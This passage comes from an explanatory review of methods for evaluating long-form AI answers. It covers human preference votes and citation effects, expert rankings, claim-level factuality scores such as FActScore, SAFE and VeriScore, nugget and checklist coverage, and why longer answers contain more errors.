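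The two coefficients for citation support attracted the most attention because they suggest that users reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues estimated them from a much smaller sample of about 800 conversations. They downloaded the cited web pages and used a Gemini model to split the answers into pairs of a claim and its citation, then label each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Experts checked some of the labels. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect on users' preferences.

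With 800 votes, each coefficient has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 or more, so the true coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations could differ by 0.1 or even 0.2. The data therefore can't show that the two kinds of citation have equal effects. Each coefficient also measures the effect of one standard deviation rather than one citation. If answers vary more in their number of supporting citations than in their number of irrelevant ones, equal coefficients would mean that each supporting citation has a smaller effect than each irrelevant one.

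An "irrelevant" citation could also be hard for a user to recognise. Miroyan and colleagues read examples and found sources on related topics and claims that differed subtly from the cited page, which a user can't notice without opening the page. Even if users ignored citations completely, both coefficients could be positive, because answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds.

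The result for Wikipedia shows how little a coefficient reveals about users' reasons. Answers that cited it did slightly worse, with a coefficient of −0.071. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers and found possible explanations other than distrust of Wikipedia. Some articles were too broad for the question, and others weren't current enough. One user who asked about sports news rejected an answer citing Wikipedia in favour of one citing a news outlet with more recent information.

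*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on whether citations themselves affect readers' trust. In it, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They were randomly assigned to see answers with no citations, one or five, and links that were either relevant or taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People checked the citations, by hovering over them to see the web address, on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

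The experiment supports the suspicion that the mere presence of a citation impresses readers, but it doesn't support the claim that readers treat all citations alike or that more citations are always better. The answers were at most three sentences long, and nobody had to choose between two answers. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

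### More sources but fewer citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, published in August 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the number of citations. Its main dataset has 12,249 votes by researchers on *SciArena*, excluding ties. A smaller one has 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions, with votes by PhD-level annotators. Both groups could open the cited sources.

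The regression includes all the features at once and lets their effects vary, for example between subjects on *SciArena*. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Feature | *SciArena* | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
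| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Mismatched references | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

Diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources:

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites eight sources once each has a diversity of 3, and so does one that cites each of them twice. The second answer has 16 citations instead of 8, and by these estimates it would be less likely to win. "Fewer citations" therefore means citing the same sources less often, and judges may still like answers that use many sources.

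A reference is mismatched if a number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list has no number in the text. Readers can see this without opening the sources, so the penalty for mismatches shows that judges disliked visibly careless referencing, but not that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

Some of the conflict with *Search Arena* may come from differences in what the studies counted. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources. In the 2026 study, citing an additional source usually raises both the number of citations, which has a negative coefficient, and their diversity, which has a positive one.

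The coefficient for the number of citations also depends on the other features in the regression. *SciArena* reports a simpler regression on votes from the same website, in which this coefficient is small and positive (0.039). The sign on one platform thus depends on how researchers analyse the votes. Leaving out diversity probably can't explain this by itself. In a rough linear calculation, omitting diversity adds its effect, multiplied by its correlation with the number of citations, to the citation coefficient. The study that included diversity reports little enough overlap between its features to keep any correlation below about 0.7. On *SciArena*, the effect of −3.5 would then rise to at most −2.3. On ResearchQA, where diversity has a much larger effect, the sign would change at a correlation of about 0.56.

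The models also got their sources in different ways. *SciArena* gives both models the same 30 excerpts from papers, so a model that cited more didn't have more material to work with. The models in *Search Arena* did their own searches. One of them won 63.9 per cent of its comparisons when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6 per cent at the normal setting. With more content, it also cited more sources and wrote longer answers. Extra citations in *Search Arena* may therefore indicate that the model found more useful information.

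Finally, researchers may read citations differently from the general public. On *SciArena*, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. A language model labelled the citations for 3,000 votes. *SciArena* grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the negative figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 for irrelevant citations in *Search Arena*. The results still fit the idea that people who know a field's papers are better at spotting a bad citation. But they could also occur if researchers ignored the citations and preferred answers that were better in other ways and happened to cite more accurately.

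ResearchQA adds less independent support than it appears to in the table. All 169 comparisons are between the same two models, and the regression has no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote longer answers with more varied citations, but people preferred its answers for their clarity, the regression would attribute that preference to length and citation diversity. The large effect of length, which doesn't appear in *SciArena*, may have arisen this way.

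### Expert rankings of research reports

Hwang and colleagues collected separate judgements on several criteria as well as overall preferences. They wanted to know whether overall preferences can validate ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a model judge scores research reports. The benchmark averages four scores:

- **Answer recall:** the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
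- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support their claims at least partly.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support.

None of these measures whether a claim is true. The citation scores measure support, and answer recall is closest to comprehensiveness.

In the main experiment, experts read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. The reports came from six systems. Two experts ranked the three reports for each of 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports.

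The experts' 55 per cent agreement counts a pair as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9 per cent if such pairs earn half credit. But half credit for all of the remaining 45 per cent of pairs would raise it to only 77.5 per cent, so they seem to have given full credit. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners for about 17 per cent of pairs, and only one of them called a tie for another 28 per cent. Some of the systems were also close in quality, and agreement was 73.1 per cent for the strongest and weakest systems alone.

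Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the experts' preferences with the benchmark's scores. The correlation between the two rankings of the systems was 0.40, or 0.60 on the pairs where the experts agreed. On individual questions, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.36, respectively.

Correlations should be higher for systems, because random disagreements average out over many questions. If a single comparison favours the better system 60 per cent of the time, that system will win most of 100 independent comparisons about 97 per cent of the time. This averaging is the main reason overall preferences can rank systems well even when individual votes are unreliable.

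The correlation of 0.40 is weak evidence by itself because six systems form only 15 pairs. The experts and the benchmark put 11 of those pairs in the same order in their final rankings, and two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about 14 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement was about Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's harder to read, but they excluded Elicit only after seeing the results.

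Experts judged relevance, recall and citations before ranking the reports, so that each criterion could be tested individually. For recall, they rated how far each report covered everything they had expected. For citations, they chose five to eight central claims and checked the evidence. Four experts judged reports for 20 questions in or near their field, and all five judged reports for 25 questions they had written themselves. The table shows how often each benchmark score favoured the same report as the experts, with the figure for the experts' own questions second.

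| Benchmark score | Agreement with overall preference (%) | Agreement with judgement on the same criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 / 25.3 | 58.3 / 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 / 22.7 | 43.3 / 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 / 49.3 | 50.0 / 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 / 49.3 | 63.3 / 53.3 |

The recall score agreed with the experts' judgements of recall more than twice as often as with their overall preferences. The experts didn't choose reports by recall alone, so a comparison with overall preferences only would have made the score look useless. For citation precision, using the separate judgements made practically no difference. Each set of questions gave only 60 or 75 pairs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap for recall is too large to dismiss.

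The experts also weighed the criteria differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own judgements of relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. An average of their votes would match neither expert's idea of a good report. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences to rank systems. They recommend separate judgements, collected with instructions that mirror the benchmark's, to validate individual scores.

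### The person who asked knows what was needed

There is a strong argument for overall preference when the judge is also the person who asked the question. Miroyan and colleagues stress that only the asker knows the intention behind it. One of their sample questions asks for the best laptop for machine learning under $1,500. An expert can check the specifications, but only the asker knows whether the laptop must also be light enough to carry to work. An answer could therefore be correct and complete by an expert's list but less useful to the asker than the other answer.

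This makes disagreement between users and experts hard to interpret. Three experts reviewed 100 of the *Search Arena* votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they disagreed, the user may have chosen badly, or the experts may not have known what the user wanted.

Judges who cast an overall vote can also consider qualities that the organisers forgot to list, and they don't have to learn a definition for each criterion. In the main experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the benchmark's combined score agreed with the experts' preferences on 51.6 per cent of pairs, and no individual score agreed on more than 47.3 per cent. The preferences also reflected qualities outside the benchmark, such as how well a report was organised.

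These preferences can be quite stable. When researchers on *SciArena* judged the same pair of answers again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94 per cent of the time. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with them 82 per cent of the time. Some disagreement between experts seems to come from lasting differences in what they value, which better instructions might not remove.

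But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so knowing what they need doesn't let them check whether a response is correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 examples from conversations in which users chose between responses. Most of the examples were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, who asked about COVID vaccine safety, dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

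## What does checking answers claim by claim add?

A vote doesn't record which of an answer's statements are wrong. To find out, evaluators split the answer into claims and compare each one with evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for this kind of checking. They requested biographies of 183 people from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Later methods change the details but mostly keep the same steps:

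1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Discard claims that nobody can check or that have nothing to do with the question.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. Label the claim as supported or not supported by that evidence.
5. Calculate precision, the share of claims that are supported.

The first step makes a real difference: in ChatGPT's biographies, 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

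At first, people checked the claims. One group corrected lists of claims generated by InstructGPT, and another labelled each claim using the English Wikipedia. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost $4 to check, whereas Gienapp and colleagues paid about $0.30 for five votes on a pair of responses. Two people who checked the same biographies agreed 88 to 96 per cent of the time, not corrected for chance.

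The second step affects the score more than one might expect. The checkers labelled some claims irrelevant and didn't look for evidence on them, but the published scores still include those claims in the total. Leaving them out gives quite different figures:

| System | Published precision (%) | Precision without irrelevant claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 64.5 |
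| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 85.4 |

PerplexityAI gains most from the first column to the second because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Both columns are defensible. The first penalises irrelevant claims, while the second measures only how well the relevant claims match Wikipedia.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 13 of them each conflicted with a single sentence in Wikipedia. For another 7, they inferred the error from what Wikipedia left out. For example, neither the page on the actress Julia Faye nor the page on *Cleopatra* mentioned the other. Five claims were subjective, and 3 had been mislabelled.

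Finally, they had language models check the claims against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The best automatic version for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score, although mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its mistakes were mostly accepting unsupported claims, so its overall scores were often further from the human scores.

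### SAFE and VeriScore

Wikipedia has good coverage of well-known people but not of everything users ask about. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore uses Google Search to find evidence. It also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant.

SAFE's other change was to add a measure of recall. If an answer makes *S* supported claims and a full answer should make *K*, then

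$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

F1@K is the F1 score calculated with this version of recall, and it is zero if no claim is supported. The formula doesn't require a list of expected facts, but it can't show which facts are missing, and any supported claim counts towards *K*.

The choice of *K* can decide which answer scores higher. Answer A from the earlier example makes 5 claims, all true, and B makes 12, of which 9 are true. If *K* is 5, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.86. If *K* is 8, A falls to 0.77 and B stays at 0.86. B scores higher whenever *K* is 7 or more. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, lists SAFE's results for GPT-4 Turbo as 95.0 with a *K* of 64 and 66.4 with a *K* of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with a *K* of 64, because a short answer can be accurate and still contain far fewer than *K* claims.

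In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE and FActScore both try to check everything. One answer they examined compares the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape, which no search will confirm or refute. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", and it split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims (that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world), so a true sentence would earn credit four times.

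VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state with details such as its time and place. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can replace "he" with a name without a separate rewriting step. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the judges had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content and because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

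People checked 320 extracted claims against search results and found 55 per cent supported, 3 per cent contradicted and 42 per cent undecided. VeriScore merges the last two groups under "unsupported", so about 94 per cent of the unsupported claims in this sample were undecided. In a separate set, one undecided claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. It may well be true, but no search result mentioned both the tigers and the period.

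For *K*, VeriScore uses the median number of claims that the tested models make on each type of question, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. VeriScore also penalizes short answers. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 on average, while an earlier version wrote 16 and scored 56.0. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure, but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims, which is easier to reach.

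### Measuring what is missing

Min and colleagues give an example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Evaluators can't detect that omission without some record of what the answer should have contained.

The oldest approach checks an answer against a list of nuggets, which are facts a good answer should include. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search systems, introduced them for question answering in 2003. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) uses AutoNuggetizer, a tool in which a language model draws up the list from retrieved documents. The model labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is welcome but not required, then judges whether the answer supports it fully, partly or not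 at all. The main score in TREC's 2024 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation counted only vital nuggets that the answer fully supported.

The list can also come from a reference answer. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split both the reference answer and the generated one into claims. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that follow from the generated answer. Any mistake in splitting or matching affects the score. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific research, compares RAGChecker's splitting with a person's. About 95 per cent of the tool's claims matched the person's, but it found only 86 per cent of the claims the person listed. Matching can be less reliable. RAGChecker relies on a tool called RefChecker, and *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) found that RefChecker missed many real contradictions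 in legal answers and flagged contradictions that weren't there, particularly on questions about the EU's data protection law.

A third option is to write questions that a complete answer should settle. For the St. Petersburg example, these would ask who won in 2017, in 2013 and in 2009. CRUD-RAG, a method that *CCRS* (2025) describes, generates questions from a reference answer and calculates

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{questions to which the generated answer gives any reply}}{\text{all questions}}$$

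By this formula, an answer that names the wrong winner in 2009 gets full credit for that question. The error lowers only a separate accuracy score, so a system judged on recall alone could raise its score by guessing.

### A comparison of three automatic measures

Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of measuring an answer's comprehensiveness against a set of documents. The first splits the documents and the answer into claims and has a language model decide for each pair whether one claim follows from the other. The second generates questions from the texts, answers them from each text and compares the results. The third gives a model the question, the documents and the answer, and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it leaves out.

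The first method needs many comparisons. With 12 claims in the answer and 40 in the documents, it has to check 2,520 relations. It was also the least accurate with all five language models that Dejl and colleagues tried, probably because it compares each pair of claims without their context.

The test used two collections of contradictory texts, in which each answer reflects a known part of the material. The labels limit which scores are plausible for each answer but don't give an exact score. The single request did best, matching the labels 85 per cent of the time with Llama 4. The best version of the question method reached 81 per cent and was much less sensitive to the choice of model.

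Dejl and colleagues then checked the output of each method on 50 examples by hand:

| Method | Outputs without any error (%) |
|---|---|
| Claim pairs | 48 |
| Questions and answers | 66 |
| Single request | 88 |

These results suggest that a more elaborate procedure isn't always better, but the gap between the last two rows probably overstates the difference. One mistake makes a whole output count as wrong, and the question method produces more detailed lists, so there are more chances for a mistake. The examples also came from the collection on which the single request did better. On the other collection, which has longer texts, the question method did better with three of the five models. Dejl and colleagues examined some of those results and found that the single request sometimes failed to match statements that had the same meaning but different wording. Retrieved documents are often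 long, so this weakness could matter in practice.

The methods also give different absolute scores. On 500 everyday questions, the most comprehensive model scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the single request. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### GAMUT: when a list of facts is the wrong standard

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, argue that even a perfect list of independent facts is not enough to judge many answers correctly. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names a few, but no particular dish is essential. If someone asks how an object reached its modern form, the answer must also give the stages in the right order. An answer that mentions every stage in the wrong order could still pass every check on the list.

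The GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A language model researched each question and drafted a plan of what a complete answer needs, and people then corrected the plan. A plan can contain single facts, lists in which every item is required, lists from which a few examples are enough, ordered processes, and relationships. Fixed rules convert the plan into simple checks, about 15 per question, and a model judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted.

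For a list of seven interchangeable dishes, one essential check asks whether the answer names at least two. Seven less important checks ask about the individual dishes. If these were the only checks, an answer with two dishes would score about 0.76, while a plain list of seven required facts would give it 0.29. (A valid eighth dish earns nothing, so the result still depends on how good the list is.)

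Within each level of importance, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks met, partly met, missing and contradicted. An answer that meets 8 checks and misses 2 scores 0.80, but one that meets 8 and contradicts 2 scores only 0.33. The final score gives essential checks a weight of 0.6, valuable ones 0.3 and background 0.1. This builds in a definite view of how bad errors are compared with omissions, but only for content on the checklist. An invented detail that contradicts none of the checks costs nothing.

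The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 per cent. It failed 29 per cent of the checks by leaving something out and 4 per cent by contradicting them. Its score rose to about 74 per cent when the questions named their subject, so that it didn't have to recognise the subject in a photograph. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge didn't change the ranking of the models, so it's unlikely that Gemini favoured its own answers when judging. But Gemini also drafted the checklists, and any bias in them towards the facts it tends to mention would remain after a change of judge, unless the human reviewers removed it.

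Chen and colleagues conclude that a plain list of required facts would be wrong for 98 per cent of their questions. That seems too high, because the figure includes lists in which every item is required, and an ordinary checklist handles those well. Lists of interchangeable examples, which appear in 86 per cent of the questions, are a better measure of the problem. Ordered processes appear in 17 per cent. The case against a plain list is therefore still strong, at least for questions like these.

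### How far the score depends on the checker

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) show how much a claim-level score can change when the answers stay the same. They applied five published methods for making language models more factual to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore. They then filtered out claims irrelevant to the request. The table shows the results for biographies, with *K* set to 20.

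| Training method | Claims per answer | Precision (%) | Precision after filter (%) | F1@K after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies are typically only a few words long. Among the models that wrote full answers, the untrained one ranked first before the filter was applied and fourth afterward, although most of these differences are too small to be significant. On a set of more varied requests, the filter lowered precision by 11 to 15 points for every model that wrote at length.

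An answer can score well for factuality without being relevant to the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and listed some famous designers. The claims were true, and the answer earned 0.93 for factuality during training, out of a maximum just under 1. VeriScore can also count a bare song title as a supported claim, or credit the same fact twice in slightly different words.

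Changing the evidence had an even larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the untrained model to above it. *FactAlign* (2024), the source of one of the five methods, had reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE, because the counts of supported claims from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93. But a correlation stays high if every answer loses a similar share of its supported claims, so it can't rule out a large drop in precision. The searches also differed, since Amatya and colleagues used only the person's own article.

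The results also depended on *K*. The same biographies by the untrained model had an F1@K of 0.442 with a *K* of 5 and 0.331 with a *K* of 29. In the last column of the table, which uses a *K* of 20, FactGRPO's advantage over the untrained model is statistically significant, but it would not be with a *K* of 23.

Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected, so the search results did support about a third of the rejected claims. If those rates held for all the claims in the biographies, a measured precision of 35 per cent would correspond to a true precision of about 57 per cent. This correction is rough, because the two researchers agreed on just 78 per cent of the claims and had balanced the sample between accepted and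 rejected ones. Still, the results suggest that VeriScore's "supported" label is much more reliable than its "unsupported" label.

The relevance filter had a similar weakness. It was right for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so the drops in the table are probably too large.

### What each method misses

Claim checking is slow and sensitive to its settings, but it can help developers see which part of a system to improve. In the best system that Ru and colleagues tested, the retrieved passages contained 83.5 per cent of the reference answer's claims, and the language model used 60.4 per cent of those. Better retrieval could have recovered some of the missing content, but more of it was already in the passages, which votes against the system wouldn't reveal.

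Voters can catch other failures that claim checking misses. Anyone comparing two biographies of Diego Suarez would probably reject the one about gardeners in general. Readers also notice when an answer is hard to follow or puts a minor detail before the main point. FActScore and VeriScore count every claim equally. The vital and okay labels, or the weights that Jafari and colleagues use, can correct for importance, but none of these methods checks whether the text is clear.

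True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose an answer correctly states that twelve patients in a drug trial had headaches and that the company withdrew the drug a month later, but the company withdrew it because a competitor's product was cheaper. Most readers will conclude that the headaches were the reason, and a checker who takes the claims one at a time will find nothing wrong. Song and colleagues describe a related problem with a sentence stating that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that one strengthened the other. A careful reader might question such a connection, but only someone who knows the subject could tell that it is false, so a paired vote may not catch the error either.

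### Claim scores and human votes on the same answers

Ru and colleagues had two people compare 280 pairs of answers from eight retrieval-augmented systems, voting separately on correctness, completeness and overall quality. They calculated how closely the difference between the two answers' RAGChecker scores followed the votes, using precision for correctness, recall for completeness and F1 for overall quality.

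| Correlation | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker and human votes | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Similarity to the reference answer and human votes | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| One person and the other | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Claim checking agreed with people fairly close to as well as people agreed with each other. Its advantage over a simple similarity measure is less certain, because each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, and the simpler measure had a slightly higher rank correlation on completeness.

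Correctness was harder to judge for both the people and the tool. RAGChecker's precision is flawed here because it treats any claim missing from the reference answer as incorrect. A true and useful addition therefore lowers the score, while a judge may reward it. The judges may also have overlooked errors that the tool found. The correlation shows how well the tool predicts the judges' votes on correctness, but it doesn't show whether the tool or the judges were closer to the truth.

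Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues made a larger comparison with 5,103 votes from *Search Arena*. AutoNuggetizer listed about 12 nuggets per question, and the answer that covered more of them won unless the scores were nearly equal. GPT-4.1 also judged the same pairs directly. In the 3,475 cases where the user had picked a winner, the results were as follows:

| Verdict | Nugget scores (%) | GPT-4.1 as judge (%) |
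|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the user | 54 | 66 |
| Opposite winner | 24 | 32 |
| Tie | 23 | 2 |

The direct judge agrees with users more often, but mainly because it hardly ever declares a tie. When each method named a winner, the nugget scores matched the user's choice 70 per cent of the time and the direct judge, GPT-4.1, matched it 68 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of *Search Arena* votes also agreed with users 68 per cent of the time, so both methods did about as well as the experts. The nugget scores have the advantage of showing which facts made the difference.

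Some disagreements had little to do with facts. One user typed only "Potatoes". One model wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other wrote about varieties and ways of cooking them. The first answer got the higher nugget score, but the user preferred the second.

The agreement between nuggets and votes is weaker evidence about correctness than it may seem. AutoNuggetizer drew its nuggets from web pages that the models had cited and from the two answers themselves. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues left out the web pages, the scores predicted votes just as well. A longer answer can contribute more nuggets to the list, and *Search Arena* users tended to prefer longer answers. If one model invents an award, the award can become a nugget that only that model's answer contains.

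## Why can the more comprehensive answer be the less correct one?

When one answer wins on comprehensiveness and the other on correctness, the more comprehensive answer may contain more errors. But judges may also notice its extra detail more easily than its mistakes, or let one bad mistake decide their vote. It's impossible to tell from the votes alone which of these happened.

### More claims, more chances of error

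Suppose each claim a system makes has a 97 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The probability that an answer with *n* claims has no errors is then 0.97ⁿ.

| | 10 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected precision (%) | 97 | 97 |
| Expected number of errors | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Chance of no errors (%) | 74 | 30 |

Each claim is equally likely to be correct in both answers, but the long answer usually contains an error and the short one usually doesn't. If judges found every error and preferred the answer with fewer, the short answer would win 60 per cent of comparisons, the long one would win 9 per cent, and the rest would be ties. The study would report a clear difference in correctness even though both answers have the same expected precision.

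Real judges miss most errors. Suppose they notice one in five, close to the rate at which Cecil and Freedman's annotators flagged faulty sections. The short answer then wins only 20 per cent of comparisons on correctness, the long one 5 per cent, and 75 per cent are ties. So when judges are careful, one system can win on correctness and the other on comprehensiveness, but the same two systems can nearly tie on correctness when judges are less careful.

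Errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. For a given precision, this clustering leaves more answers with no errors, so it narrows the gap between short and long answers.

### When the evidence runs out

A longer answer may also contain claims that are less likely to be true. Suppose the retrieved passages provide enough material for 10 claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being true. The model then adds 10 more from memory, each with an 80 per cent chance. The last column shows the result if a better retriever also found passages for the second 10.

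| | 10 claims from passages | Plus 10 from memory | Plus 10 from better passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true claims | 9.8 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Expected errors | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected precision (%) | 98 | 89 | 98 |
| Chance of no errors (%) | 82 | 9 | 67 |

If all the claims are relevant, the additions from memory nearly double the useful content, but they also multiply the errors by eleven. With better passages, the answer contains more true claims and fewer errors than with additions from memory, so it should score higher on both correctness and comprehensiveness.

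The figures in this example are invented, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured a real decline in precision. They asked GPT-4o, which had no retrieved documents, for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

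A 4-point drop in precision matters more when the text is five times as long. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the 500-word biographies contain nearly nine times as many errors as the 100-word ones. If their first 100 words are as accurate as the short version, the other 400 have a precision of about 89.5 per cent, so the additional claims are less reliable but still mostly true.

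Some of the decline may come from how the claims were checked. If a Wikipedia article didn't support a claim, the checker ran one Google search, and if that didn't support it either, the checker counted the claim as an error. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when they are true.

Zhao and colleagues think the model uses its most reliable facts first, then less certain ones. In one test, GPT-4o's precision was 86.0 per cent when it wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their career, and 88.3 per cent when it split the 400 words between the two topics. The amount of text already written made hardly any difference. A section on someone's career was 92.5 per cent accurate after about 100 words on their early life and 92.3 per cent accurate after about 400.

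One of their examples fits this explanation less well. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became chief justice of Andhra Pradesh. The 100-word version had already dated the start of his term to February 2010, so the model hadn't run out of facts but had changed the date of one it had already included.

Even when a model is given a source, the later parts of a long answer can follow it less closely. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how well the source document supported each fifth of a model's summary. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the average score fell from 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last, but Mistral 7B's rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. When Llama summarised one set of documents in pieces and merged the results, the gap between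 the last fifth and the rest shrank from about 10 points to 2. The scores measure only support from the source, so a true claim that the model added from memory would lower them too.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports a related result for models that describe pictures. False details appeared earlier when the model received only the middle third of a picture, and also when the prompt already contained two sentences describing the picture and asked for other details. In both cases the model had fewer obvious things left to describe, which suggests that length isn't the whole cause.

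### Whether one error leads to another

A language model bases each new word on the text it has already written, so an early mistake could cause later ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, July 2026) looked for this effect in more than 50 models, using six tasks in which every problem has exactly one correct long output. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting what a program will return, and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its complement.

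The models were more accurate early in an output than later. Earlier errors also predicted later ones. When 15 per cent of the items so far were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time.

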